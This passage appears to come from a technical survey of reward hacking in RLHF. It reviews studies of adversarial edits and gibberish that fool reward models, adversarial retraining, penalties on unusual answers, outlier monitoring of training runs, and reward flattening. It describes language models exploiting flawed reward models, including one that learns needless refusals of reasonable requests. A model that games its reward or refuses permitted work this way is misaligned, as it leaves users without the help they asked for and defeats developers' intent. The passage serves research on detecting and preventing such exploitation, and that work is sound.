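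Tamber and colleagues found an even larger difference between what an attacker can find and what training does. Small edits could fool their standard 3-billion-parameter reward model in at least 93% of cases. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter language model against a similar reward model of the same size, with a small KL penalty. Gemini 3 Flash, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answers 55.5% of the time and the starting model's 39.2% of the time. The judge may share some of the reward model's biases, but an easily fooled reward model still seems to have been useful for training.

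The gibberish search was further from ordinary training. It used no KL penalty, and it substituted tokens so that it could move outside natural language. A penalty would not necessarily prevent gibberish. By the formula for the optimal model, with β at 0.1, a 26.3-point advantage outweighs a rarity of about one in 10^114. But reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the language model writes, and it would never write one that rare by chance. It would have to reach the gibberish through a series of less strange responses, each scoring higher than the last. The low scores of the shortened gibberish suggest that this route isn't always available, though there may be others.

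Benchmarks of known tricks provide a different failure rate. *HARVE* (2026) reports tests of eight open reward models with up to 20 billion parameters on pairs of genuine and manipulated answers. On average, the models scored the genuine answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. In a category named "hedge stripping", one model did so in only 21% of pairs, far below chance. The largest model did worse than several smaller ones on most categories. These failure rates depend on which manipulations the benchmark includes, and a language model in training may produce those far more or far less often.

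### Retraining on the examples

Researchers can use the adversarial responses they find as training data. Bukharin and colleagues paired each one with an ordinary response that scored above average and labelled the ordinary response as better. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked.

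This required no new human labels, but it assumed that the adversarial responses were actually worse. Human judges found that the attack on Nemotron 340B succeeded 79% of the time, so about a fifth of the labels from a similar attack would be wrong or describe a tie. The reward models that Bukharin and colleagues retrained were smaller, with 8 billion parameters.

Language models trained against the new reward models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary reward models. In the simulated experiment, the best gold score rose only slightly, and most of the benefit was that performance fell less after its peak. The procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF, because each round requires training another attacker and another reward model. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, going from 83.3% to 84.0%.

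Correcting 1,000 errors helped during later training, which suggests that each example represented a whole class of text that the reward model overrated. If each error were specific to one response, the corrections would do nothing for the millions of other responses that a language model might write.

Adding more than about 1,000 examples made results worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect the reward model overfitted because the examples were too alike. They compared their method with one that uses randomly chosen answers to other prompts as negative examples. That method was a strong competitor, but training against its reward models was less stable. This fits the random-text results, since reward models already score most irrelevant text low and have less to learn from it.

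A reward model that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to another. Tamber and colleagues point out that Bukharin and colleagues did not test their retrained reward models against standard attacks from other research. Tamber's group combined several kinds of adversarial training and tested the result against different kinds of edits. The success rate of simple letter and word changes fell from 93% to 63%, and that of token swaps guided by the reward model's gradients fell from 95% to 65%. The training had not included word replacements suggested by a separate language model, and these still succeeded 97% of the time, down from 99%. However, they took an average of 83 editing steps instead of 49.

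The combined training still helped in RLHF. Language models trained against the resulting reward models stayed closer to their starting point, and the judge preferred their answers by a small margin, for example 46.5% to 42.5%, with the rest ties. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* extends the approach to reward models that check each step of a solution. One model learns to produce mistakes that the reward model has to catch.

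Pathmanathan and Huang also retrained reward models with the errors they had found, which added about 10% to the preference data. The new reward models were on average less sensitive to misspellings, repetition and padding, though slightly more sensitive to capital letters. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, but with 512 test pairs, differences this small could be chance. When they trained an existing reward model further on the errors alone, however, accuracy on the second dataset fell to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

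## Measuring how unusual the top-scoring answers are

Optimised gibberish is unlike anything in a preference dataset, but most high-scoring answers are harder to classify. Two research groups have measured how unusual such answers are, one using best-of-N on problems with checkable answers and the other using reinforcement learning on chat prompts. Both measured how far an answer was from the starting model's ordinary answers. This distance can differ from the answer's distance from the reward model's training data.

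### A penalty for unusual answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) adapts a technique for encouraging exploration in reinforcement learning. In the original technique, a small network learns to make predictions about situations an agent has already met, and the agent earns a bonus for reaching situations where the predictions are poor. The paper replaces this bonus with a penalty.

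The method uses a trained reward model whose weights stay fixed. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the reward model's hidden states after the tenth layer from the same prompt and answer. It trains on up to 5,000 answers that the language model wrote to GSM8K training problems, and these answers don't need to be graded. The predictor should then be accurate on similar answers and inaccurate on unusual ones, so the squared distance between its output and the actual hidden states, α, measures how unusual an answer is.

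Next, they rescale the reward model's score r and the error α so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-N then selects the answer with the highest value of

r − λα.

The text of the paper by Yu and colleagues gives that formula, but the plot labels show a weighted mix, (1 − λ)r − λα. The main results match a λ of 0.8. At that setting, an answer that is one standard deviation more unusual needs a score four standard deviations higher to make up for it. At λ = 1, the reward model's score has no effect, and the most typical answer is chosen.

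The language model was a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The reward model came from the OpenAssistant project and was similar in size to other models with roughly 0.6 to 1 billion parameters. The test problems came from GSM8K, MATH-500 (500 harder mathematics problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks that are mostly not mathematical). The table shows the percentage of correct answers at N = 512 and, in brackets, the highest percentage at any N.

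| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5 (79.3) | 8.5 (11.5) | 1.7 (17.3) |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1 (82.6) | 10.1 (12.3) | 11.0 (18.5) |
| Typicality alone | 80.3 (81.3) | 11.9 (13.6) | 22.1 (22.9) |

On GSM8K, the penalty added 9.6 points to accuracy at N = 512. Yu and colleagues report a 15.5% improvement, which is the relative gain from the reward model's accuracy at N = 512 to the best accuracy with the penalty at any N. Accuracy with the penalty fell by 1.5 points from its peak, although they describe it as rising throughout.

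Typicality alone did almost as well as the combined rule on GSM8K and better on the other two sets. On BIG-Bench Hard, the combined rule was half as accurate as typicality alone, even though it gives the reward model's score little weight. So the penalty did not remove all of the harm caused by the reward model there.

A penalty of this kind can help even if the reward model has no special weakness on unusual answers. Suppose that u measures how unusual an answer is and that its quality is V = −u + W, where W is normal with mean zero and variance a. The score is V + X, where X is normal noise with mean zero and variance b, unrelated to u or W. For an answer with score s and unusualness u, the expected quality is

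E[V | s, u] = m·s − (1 − m)·u, where m = a/(a + b).

Unusual answers are worse on average in this example, so u provides information about quality that the noisy score lacks. The right estimate of quality therefore includes a penalty for unusualness whenever the score contains noise. This means the gain from the penalty is not evidence of exploitation by itself. The fall in accuracy as N grows is better evidence.

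Not every measure of unusualness works. When Yu and colleagues trained the predictor to match an untrained network instead of the reward model, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was at most 74.9% for any λ. A predictor that reproduced the reward model's hidden states more accurately was also slightly worse for selection, reaching 78.4% to 80.2% accuracy, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for simpler predictors. Yu and colleagues suggest that the better predictor also reproduced the hidden states of unusual answers, so its errors no longer distinguished those answers from others.

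### Comparing the winners with random answers

Independent error cannot make selected answers worse than a random sample. Checking whether they are worse here requires the accuracy at N = 1, where the selected answer is a random one. Yu and colleagues plot this accuracy but don't give the figures, though their tables imply an upper limit. Every selection rule has the same accuracy at N = 1, so that accuracy cannot exceed the lowest of the rules' peak accuracies. That limit is 77.0% on GSM8K, 11.5% on MATH-500 and 17.3% on BIG-Bench Hard, give or take about a point of sampling error.

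On BIG-Bench Hard, the answers the reward model chose at N = 512 were almost certainly worse than random answers. If they weren't, random answers would be correct at most 1.7% of the time, and the reward model would have had to raise accuracy tenfold at some smaller N and then lose the whole gain by N = 512.

On GSM8K, it is less clear whether the reward model's choices were worse than random answers. The plot's axis begins at 70%, which puts the accuracy of a random answer between about 70% and 77%, a range that includes the reward model's 71.5%. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy under the penalty based on an untrained network as flat or declining as N grows. If that is literally true of the rule that used only this penalty, its peak of 77.0% was at N = 1, which is the accuracy of a random answer, and the reward model's choices were more than five points worse. The printed figures don't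 settle this for MATH-500 either.

### Why the winners counted as unusual

In one GSM8K problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, which is four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The correct answer, the difference between Raymond's laundry and David's, is 100 pounds. The answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 works through the problem in numbered steps and correctly finds that David does 100 pounds. But it then halves David's laundry instead of Sarah's and gets a difference of 50. Yu and colleagues put its score at the 99.8th percentile. With the penalty, it drops to 996th place.

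The laundry answer scored only 0.15, which is barely above average for answers in general if that figure is on the rescaled scale. A correct answer to another problem scored 0.31 and ranked 976th among the answers to that problem. The laundry answer therefore outscored the other answers to its problem without having an extreme absolute score, and a developer watching for unusually large values would have missed it.

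The laundry answer reads normally, but it lacks the required last line. The instructions told the language model to finish with its numerical answer after four hash signs. In their case studies, Yu and colleagues show three wrong answers with high scores, all missing this line, and three correct answers with low scores, all including it.

Formatting may account for much of the result. Yu and colleagues note that most answers to easy problems contain the right number, but some don't follow the format, and selecting for typicality filters those out. This would raise accuracy only if the grader marks correct numbers in the wrong format as errors. The result on BIG-Bench Hard also suggests a formatting effect. Most of its tasks have a short list of possible answers, so guessing should do far better than 1.7% unless the grader rejects many answers for their form. Regrading the selected answers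 for content alone would show how much of the 9.6-point gain on GSM8K came from better mathematics.

The paper's scatter plots are easy to misread because they reverse the sign of the penalty. A large α in the formula marks an unusual answer, but the "pessimism" in the plots must be −α, which is high for familiar answers. The plots show low pessimism for wrong answers with high scores and high pessimism for well-formatted answers, so reading pessimism as α would make the exploits the familiar answers. That would contradict the caption, which describes answers with low pessimism as having little support in the distribution, and it would not explain why the laundry answer falls in the ranking when pessimism is included.

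However, an answer that is familiar to the language model may be unfamiliar to the reward model. In discussing these plots, Yu and colleagues call reward models "distributional fitness measures" and suggest that the well-formatted answers score badly because their style differs from the dominant one in the reward model's training data. The low-scoring correct answers would then be outside the reward model's training distribution, and the high-scoring wrong ones inside it. Their introduction gives the opposite explanation, that best-of-N increasingly selects answers from outside that distribution.

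They did not measure distance from the reward model's preference data, so the experiment can't show which of these explanations is right. But a conversational solution without hash signs, though unusual for a language model told to use them, is probably ordinary for a reward model trained on chat. If so, the error is more like the learned preference for long answers than the high scores for gibberish.

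### Large errors on rare answers

There is a mathematical reason to worry about answers the starting model rarely produces. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how best-of-N depends on coverage, meaning how well the starting model's samples cover the answers that matter. It measures a reward model's accuracy by ε², the mean squared error over the starting model's answers.

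That average can be small even when the error on a rare answer is large. If ε² is 0.01, an answer that the starting model writes once in 100 samples can have an error of 1, since 0.01 × 1² = 0.01. An answer that it writes once in 10,000 samples can have an error of 10. Best-of-N has a 95% chance of drawing the first answer at N = 300 and the second at N = 30,000. It selects a drawn answer if the error raises that answer's score enough.

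Huang and colleagues construct a case in which best-of-N falls short of the best alternative by at least

(1 − e^(−3)) · √(Nε²/32),

or about 0.17 · ε√N. A hundredfold increase in N makes this tenfold larger. The result establishes what can go wrong when a reward model is accurate on average, but actual reward models need not have their errors in the worst possible places.

Their remedy limits how far selection can move the distribution of answers. Let p be the starting distribution and q the distribution after selection. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error of the selected answers is at most

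ε · √(1 + χ²), where 1 + χ² = E_q[q/p].

Like KL, χ² is a divergence, but it depends on how many times likelier each answer has become, while KL depends only on the logarithm of that factor. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times likelier, so its average error is at most ε√N. This bound grows at the same rate as the shortfall in the constructed case. Keeping χ² small limits the possible damage, whatever the pattern of the reward model's errors.

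According to Yu and colleagues, this method stops quality from falling as N grows but seldom beats ordinary best-of-N at a well-chosen N. They object that it restrains all rare answers in the same way, including those that are rare because they are unusually good.

### Outliers in a compressed representation

Reinforcement learning can move a language model much further from its original behaviour than best-of-N can, so the exploits it finds might be easier to recognise as unusual. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) looked for these exploits with InfoRM, a reward model with an information bottleneck between the hidden state and the score.

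InfoRM turns each response into a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of several coordinates. It draws a point from that distribution, and a small network calculates the score from the point. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty, which for each coordinate is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

A coordinate that doesn't depend on the response can keep μ at 0 and σ at 1, which gives a penalty of zero. The penalty is about 2.3 for a coordinate with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5. InfoRM therefore tends to keep information about a response only if it predicts people's preferences well enough to outweigh the penalty.

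Miao and colleagues describe this as filtering out information irrelevant to human preference. But relevance is measured only by the labels, so training favors keeping any spurious feature that helps predict them, such as length. In practice, language models trained against InfoRM wrote shorter answers than those trained against a standard reward model. InfoRM also scored 1.2 to 3.8 points higher on RewardBench, depending on the underlying language model.

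To measure how unusual a response is, they collect responses from the language model before reinforcement learning and calculate the mean m and covariance matrix Σ of their points in the compressed space. The distance of a new point s from this group is

D = √((s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m)).

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the ordinary responses vary in each direction. A shift of 1 gives a distance of 0.1 in a direction where their standard deviation is 10, and a distance of 10 where it is 0.1.

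GPT-4 judged which optimised responses were "hacked", using instructions that listed common symptoms, including excessive caution, answers that miss the question, and wordy or repetitive text. A response labelled "hacked" therefore looks like a known kind of exploitation, but it may not have had a high score, and the listed fault may not be what raised its score.

Miao and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They report that hacked responses were outliers for every model on all 15 datasets, while other optimised responses stayed close to those of the starting model. In a comparison using Llama 2 and one dataset, only the Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the hacked responses from the others. The groups overlapped heavily when measured by straight-line distance or the angle between vectors.

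Arithmetic could explain some of this pattern. If the score were a linear function of s, any response scoring ten standard deviations above the starting model's average would be at a distance of at least 10, whether it was an exploit or an excellent answer. InfoRM's last stage isn't linear, so this holds only approximately. The arithmetic also can't explain why, with Llama 2, responses optimised against a standard reward model were far from the starting model's responses in InfoRM's space, because that training didn't optimise InfoRM's score.

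The same paper also gives evidence against a simple version of the claim about top scores. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in the standard reward model's representation did not reliably correspond to hacked responses, and they conclude that hacked responses stand out only in InfoRM's compressed space. But developers usually optimise against standard reward models. If exploits succeed because they are unfamiliar to the model scoring them, we would expect them to stand out in that model's representation too.

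This negative result comes from a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, and t-SNE preserves which points are neighbours better than it preserves long distances. The result also doesn't directly contradict the best-of-N results, because those used an intermediate layer and a different measure of unusualness.

### Outliers that are not exploits, and exploits that are not outliers

Judging a single response by its distance requires two error rates, the share of outliers that are not hacked and the share of hacked responses that are not outliers. The body of the paper plots the two groups but gives neither rate. Miao and colleagues put their analysis of the measure's reliability in an appendix.

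The outlier test allows a rough estimate of how many flagged responses are not hacked. If the starting model's points follow a normal distribution, the squared distance D² follows a chi-squared distribution, and the test flags a response when a distance that large would have a probability below 1%. Even when it works as intended, the test therefore flags 1% of responses that resemble the starting model's. If it also catches every hacked response, about half of its flags are wrong when 1% of responses are hacked, and only about 2% are wrong when 30% are hacked.

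The actual rate of false alarms could be higher because Miao and colleagues discard the reference group's most distant points to bring it closer to a normal distribution. This reduces the group's measured spread and makes ordinary responses look more unusual. Good optimised responses may also differ from the starting model's responses because they are better.

The second rate depends on GPT-4's labels. Answers that use an exploit missing from the list of symptoms would not count as hacked, so the test could miss the exploit and the plots would not show the failure. Confident falsehoods might be one example, since they can be short, direct and on topic.

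The test is more useful for monitoring a whole training run. The share of flagged responses stayed low early in training and then rose sharply as outliers appeared in the plots. A developer could stop training at that point without knowing which responses were exploits.

Excessive caution shows why it matters which responses an answer is compared with. Miao and colleagues found more hacking on prompts that test harmlessness, where a language model can learn to refuse reasonable requests. Their starting models were trained on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and may have rarely refused such requests. But the reward models were trained partly on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, in which cautious replies are presumably common. A needless refusal could therefore be unusual compared with the starting model's responses but still resemble the reward model's training data.

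### When the unusual answer is better

Yu and colleagues' objection to restraining rare answers also applies to their own method. The penalty α depends on how hard it is to predict an answer's hidden states, not on whether the score is wrong. An exploit and an ingenious solution therefore receive the same penalty if they are equally hard to predict. Unusual text is also not generally overrated, since random tokens score very low.

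Their theory avoids this problem by assuming that novelty never makes an answer better. It represents answers as normally distributed points that can vary in familiar and unfamiliar directions. True quality depends only on the familiar directions, while the reward model also responds to the unfamiliar ones. Under these assumptions, penalizing variation in the unfamiliar directions can bring best-of-N ever closer, in relative terms, to the result a perfect reward model would give as N grows.

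The theory also doesn't predict the fall in accuracy that motivates the method. In the theory, the reward model's error behaves like independent normal noise, so ordinary best-of-N keeps improving as N grows and always achieves the same fraction of the best possible result. With a quality variance of 0.8 and an error variance of 0.2, that fraction is about 89%.

School mathematics is an easy test of the objection because the language model already solves most GSM8K problems, so the typical answer is usually right, and an original method earns no extra credit. A penalty on novelty might do more harm in research or creative writing, or on problems the model nearly always fails, where a correct solution is itself unusual. A more direct test would compare answers with the same score and check whether the unusual ones are worse. If the reward model's errors were unrelated to unusualness, any difference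 should be no larger than chance would produce. Yu and colleagues had up to 1,000 scored answers to a problem and a way to grade them, but they don't report this comparison.

Miao and colleagues provide some evidence on what a penalty costs. Their regulariser subtracts γD from the reward during reinforcement learning, where γ sets its strength. They justify it as a form of pessimism, which means scoring a response by the lowest value that the evidence allows. Suppose the score is θ·h, where h is the response's representation and θ is a vector of weights. The preference data give an estimate θ̂ and leave a range of plausible weights around it:

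(θ − θ̂)ᵀ A (θ − θ̂) ≤ B.

The matrix A is large in directions where the compared responses differed a lot, and B sets the size of the range. The lowest score within this range is

θ̂·h − √(B · hᵀA⁻¹h).

The second term is large when h points in a direction that the comparisons hardly tested. If A is proportional to Σ and the average representation is zero, this term is a multiple of D.

That step assumes that the preference data consist of responses from the starting model. In these experiments, the data came instead from Anthropic's datasets, and the starting models had been trained separately on ShareGPT. The regulariser therefore keeps responses close to the starting model's in InfoRM's space, but the reward model may not have the most evidence there.

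The distance penalty still worked better than a KL penalty. Miao and colleagues trained language models against InfoRM with each penalty and asked GPT-4 to compare the results. On prompts that test helpfulness, the distance penalty won 51% to 62% of comparisons and lost 13% to 17%, and the rest were ties. On harmlessness prompts, it won 30% to 33% and lost 24% to 28%.

Compared with no penalty, the distance penalty made little difference on helpfulness prompts, where it won 26% to 32% and lost 19% to 28%. It helped more on harmlessness prompts, winning 35% to 44% and losing 16% to 20%. So on helpfulness prompts, where InfoRM showed no obvious hacking, the KL penalty apparently prevented useful improvements in the language models, while the distance penalty prevented few or none. A differently tuned KL penalty might have done better, and GPT-4 has its own biases. But the results support the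 objection to penalising everything that the starting model would rarely write, and they suggest that how much improvement is lost depends heavily on how one measures novelty.

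## Flattening the reward at the high end

A developer can discount high scores so that the reward used in training rises with the reward model's score up to some level and hardly rises after that. This is easy to add to an existing reward model because it only requires applying a formula to the scores, without examining the answers to measure how unusual they are.

### The chance of beating a reference answer

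Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived such a formula from a definition of what RLHF should achieve. Suppose that an answer is good if it would beat a reference answer to the same prompt. The goal is a language model that writes what the starting model would write, restricted to good answers. By Bayes' rule, that model's probability for each answer is proportional to

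p(y | x) · Pr(good | x, y).

With β = 1, the optimal model for a reward u gives each answer a probability proportional to p(y | x) · exp(u). The two are the same if u is the logarithm of Pr(good | x, y). Under the Bradley-Terry model, this probability is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference answer's score. The reward should therefore be

u = log σ(r − r_ref).

The log-sigmoid transformation equals the Bradley-Terry training loss with the sign reversed, for a pair in which the answer beat the reference. The reward therefore goes nearly flat when the answer scores far above the reference, approaching zero without reaching it. The reward rises by about one point per point of score far below the reference, by half a point at the reference, and by less than 0.00005 ten points above it.

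In an example from Wang and colleagues, one answer has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. Their raw scores differ by 2.3, so at β = 1, optimising raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about 10. After the transformation, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01.

Each prompt needs its own reference because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine the average level of scores for a prompt. For helpfulness, the reference was the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores, estimated from 64 sampled answers per prompt. For harmlessness, it was the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that".

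### Results for the log-sigmoid reward

Wang and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid transformation on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, using reward models of 220 million parameters and a small PaLM 2 language model. They trained with many settings of β and compared the results at similar KL divergences. They evaluated the answers with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and with a larger PaLM 2 model that compared each answer with one from the starting model. The log-sigmoid results did better on both evaluations at every KL divergence.

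The transformation also reduced two known exploits. Language models trained for helpfulness on raw scores tended to write lists, and those trained for harmlessness often told the user to consult a doctor, therapist or other professional. Both were much less common with the log-sigmoid reward. At matched KL divergences, fewer of the optimised answers had very high or very low scores. The drop in very low scores suggests that training focused more on prompts where the language model was still doing badly.

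Neither part of the formula helped alone. Subtracting the reference score without the log-sigmoid made no difference. The formula for the optimal model predicts this, because a constant added to every answer's score cancels out. Applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero made results worse than using raw scores. Zero can be far too low for some prompts, so the reward flattens before the answers are good. It can also be far too high, in which case the log-sigmoid changes nothing.

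### What flattening does to an exploit

Suppose an exploit scores 10 points above the reference, a sound answer scores 2 points above it, and the starting model is equally likely to write either. At β = 1, optimising raw scores favours the exploit by e^8, or about 2,980 to 1. With the log-sigmoid reward, the ratio is σ(10)/σ(2), or about 1.14 to 1. The exploit is still favoured, but if it starts out much rarer than the sound answer, it now stays rare.

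The protection weakens as β falls because the ratio is raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, the result is about 3.6 to 1.

In the earlier invented example, where one output in a thousand is an exploit, optimising raw scores at β = 0.5 raised exploits to 75% of outputs and resulted in an average quality of −1.1. The log-sigmoid reward, with its reference at the 85th percentile, reduces exploits to about 0.7% of outputs and raises average quality to about 0.8.

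Raising β to 1 and keeping the raw scores improves the ordinary answers about as much as flattening does, but 5% of the answers are still exploits. So flattening is not equivalent to a stronger KL penalty here. If there were no exploits, though, flattening would lower quality, because raw scores at β = 0.5 would give an average quality of 1.6, about twice what the log-sigmoid reward gives.

### Noise, exploitation and diminishing returns

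Wang and colleagues justify the transformation with both reasons for discounting high scores. They doubt that a reward model can reliably tell a 99% answer from a 99.9% one, so without the transformation, large shifts in probability would follow noisy preferences. They also say flattening discourages a language model from optimising the reward model "outside the range of its validity".

Normal, independent noise of constant size calls for shrinking every score by the same fraction, not for flattening. But the noise in a Bradley-Terry score should grow as the gap widens. Suppose that a developer estimates the gap between two answers by having people compare them n times. The standard error is about

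1 / √(n · P(1 − P)),

where P is the chance that the better answer wins. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 400 comparisons if the answers are evenly matched and about 100,000 if one of them wins 99.9% of the time. Large gaps are therefore much noisier than small ones, and they deserve a larger discount even if nothing is being exploited.

Flattening the reward is also justified even when the reward model makes no errors, because Bradley-Terry scores measure how consistently people prefer an answer, not how much better it is. If the reference answer is already good, a person would notice little difference between an answer that beats it 99% of the time and one that beats it 99.9% of the time.

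In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) base their reward on this kind of diminishing return, which economists assume when they model how much people value more of a good. The reward grows only logarithmically above a threshold and falls steeply below it. They applied it to a harmlessness score and added an unchanged helpfulness score. On harmlessness, an automated judge preferred the resulting model to an ordinarily trained one in 75% of the comparisons that weren't ties. But when they removed the flattening above the threshold and kept the steeper penalty below it, harmlessness fell slightly and helpfulness rose slightly, so flattening the high end made little difference in that experiment.

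A flat top can be optimal even when every score is correct. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that, among rewards between 0 and B, a step function gives the highest average quality after optimisation with a KL penalty. It assigns B to every response above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. With rewards limited to this range, optimisation can make one response at most exp(B/β) times more likely relative to another, where β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. The best reward applies this full factor to every response that is better than the optimised model's average, which is the threshold.

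Their experiments compared a smoothed version of the step with capping the score at B. With one decoding method, capping reduced the average score from 3.10 to 2.96, about the same as without optimisation, while the smoothed step raised it to 3.37. They attribute this to the fact that capping doesn't distinguish good answers from merely acceptable ones. With another decoding method, capping did slightly better than the raw score. However, these averages come from the same reward model that guided the optimisation, so they don't measure whether exploitation decreased. GPT-4 rated the smoothed step's answers as better than or equal to those of each alternative about two-thirds of the time, but ties count in the smoothed step's favour, so even two identical methods would score above 50%.

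### Bounded rewards in reinforcement learning

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists bounded rewards among the remedies for optimisation that turns small errors into systematic exploitation. The most detailed tests are by Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They propose two principles: the reward should have an upper limit, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off gradually. Their own reward, Preference as Reward (PAR), is

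(1/M) · Σ σ(r − r_ref,m),

where the sum runs over M reference answers from the starting model. It is the average chance, according to the reward model, that the answer beats one of them. It lies between 0 and 1, so unlike the log-sigmoid reward it flattens at the low end as well. One reference answer worked about as well as ten.

To test the first principle, Fu and colleagues trained a language model with 2 billion parameters and varied β and the maximum reward. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy score and improved the win rate against the starting model, with DeepSeek-V3 as judge. Lowering the maximum reward had a similar effect. Less optimisation was better in both cases, which would be true of overoptimisation from any cause.

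For the second principle, they compared several S-shaped rewards. Those centred on the reference answers' scores did better than uncentred ones. When the curve stayed flat at first and then rose abruptly, the model learned slowly and exploitation followed later in training. That curve was bounded too, so limiting the reward is not enough to prevent exploitation.

They then compared PAR with other methods after one pass through the training data, with β at 0.005. The table gives length-corrected win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval and scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations.

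| Reward | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no optimisation | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Clipping may have failed because its ceiling rises with the running mean of the language model's scores, so the model can always gain by scoring higher. ODIN's length-free quality score also ended at 0%, with answers about four times as long as the starting model's.

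The log-sigmoid reward prevented a collapse, but there was still a decline. Its upper limit is as firm as PAR's, so that can't explain the difference between them. However, its reference is higher than PAR's, at the 85th percentile, so it flattens later. It also has no lower limit, so a very bad answer can still produce a very large negative reward.

### Exploitation or unstable training

Fu and colleagues offer another explanation for PAR's success, which concerns the training algorithm more than the reward model. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward. Very large rewards make this prediction harder, and a bad critic causes erratic updates to the language model. Their plots show a much steadier critic with PAR.

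They support this with a proof that the variance of the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With their γ of 0.999, that limit is a million, so the plots are better evidence than the theorem.

The 0.1% win rate with raw scores is far below the 50% of an unoptimised model. Independent error can't explain this, but exploitation and unstable training both could, and the training curves of other models suggest that both happened. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the proxy score rose between about 1,500 and 2,500 steps but the answers didn't improve, which is consistent with exploitation. The proxy score then collapsed, and the win rate fell to zero. Exploits raise the proxy score, so its collapse was a failure of training.

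The exploits took different forms. One prompt asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, and the answer began with "enchanting architectural mosaics" and continued as a string of technical and cosmic terms, presumably unlike anything in the preference data. Another prompt asked how the price of a Caribbean holiday compares with that of a trip to Las Vegas. The answer praised Caribbean beaches and resorts at length, in ordinary prose, but never compared prices.

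Fu and colleagues also tried group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic. PAR made less difference there, which they take as support for the critic explanation. But exploitation still occurred when an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on raw scores. Its win rate fell from about 68% to 52% while the proxy score kept rising. With PAR, the win rate ended near 62%.

GRPO may also undo some of the flattening. For each answer, it subtracts the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose five answers score 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 points above the reference. PAR's rewards for them all lie between 0.997 and 1, but after the division the highest answer is still 0.81 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.41 for raw scores. PPO as run in the PAR paper also standardises, but over a batch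 that covers many prompts.

PAR's benefits have other limits. It hardly improved the best result during training and mainly kept quality from falling afterwards, which made the choice of stopping point matter less. With Qwen3-4B under GRPO, raw scores led to a slightly higher win rate than PAR, about 84% compared with 81%. Two of the paper's own authors judged 200 comparisons involving PAR's answers and preferred PAR's about 70% of the time, close to the automated judge's 68.5%.

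### How much a bound limits

A bounded reward limits how far the optimised model can move from the reference model, but the limit depends on β. If every reward lies between 0 and B, no answer can become more than exp(B/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model, so the KL divergence is at most B/β. With PAR, B is 1, so at β = 0.005 the KL divergence can be at most 200, which is not far below the 250 of the language model that wrote the gymnastics summary.

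At that β, the optimal model would still be far more likely to produce the exploit at +10 than the sound answer at +2. PAR gives them rewards of 0.99995 and 0.881. Dividing the difference by 0.005 and taking the exponential gives odds of about 22 billion to 1. The odds between the exploit at +10 and another at +15 are only 1.009 to 1. Flattening therefore leaves a strong incentive to reach an extreme score, but almost no incentive to push it higher. PAR probably succeeds at this β partly because training stops well short of the optimum.

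Fu and colleagues also found that the reward model's predicted chance of beating the starting model's answer tracked DeepSeek-V3's win rates up to about 0.8, but less closely above that. A chance of 0.8 corresponds to a reward gap of only 1.4 points between the two answers, so the predictions became less reliable long before scores were extreme. At that gap, PAR's slope is still 64% of its maximum.

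### Differences between equally good answers

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to reward models giving different scores to equally good answers. One prompt in the paper asks for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Six players who won titles are all correct answers, but a Skywork reward model scores Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, at −19.3. It scores Jack Sock, who won nothing that year, slightly higher than Farah, at −18.8. A language model can learn from these differences even though they are unrelated to correctness, and benchmarks that only pair a correct answer with an incorrect one would miss most of them.

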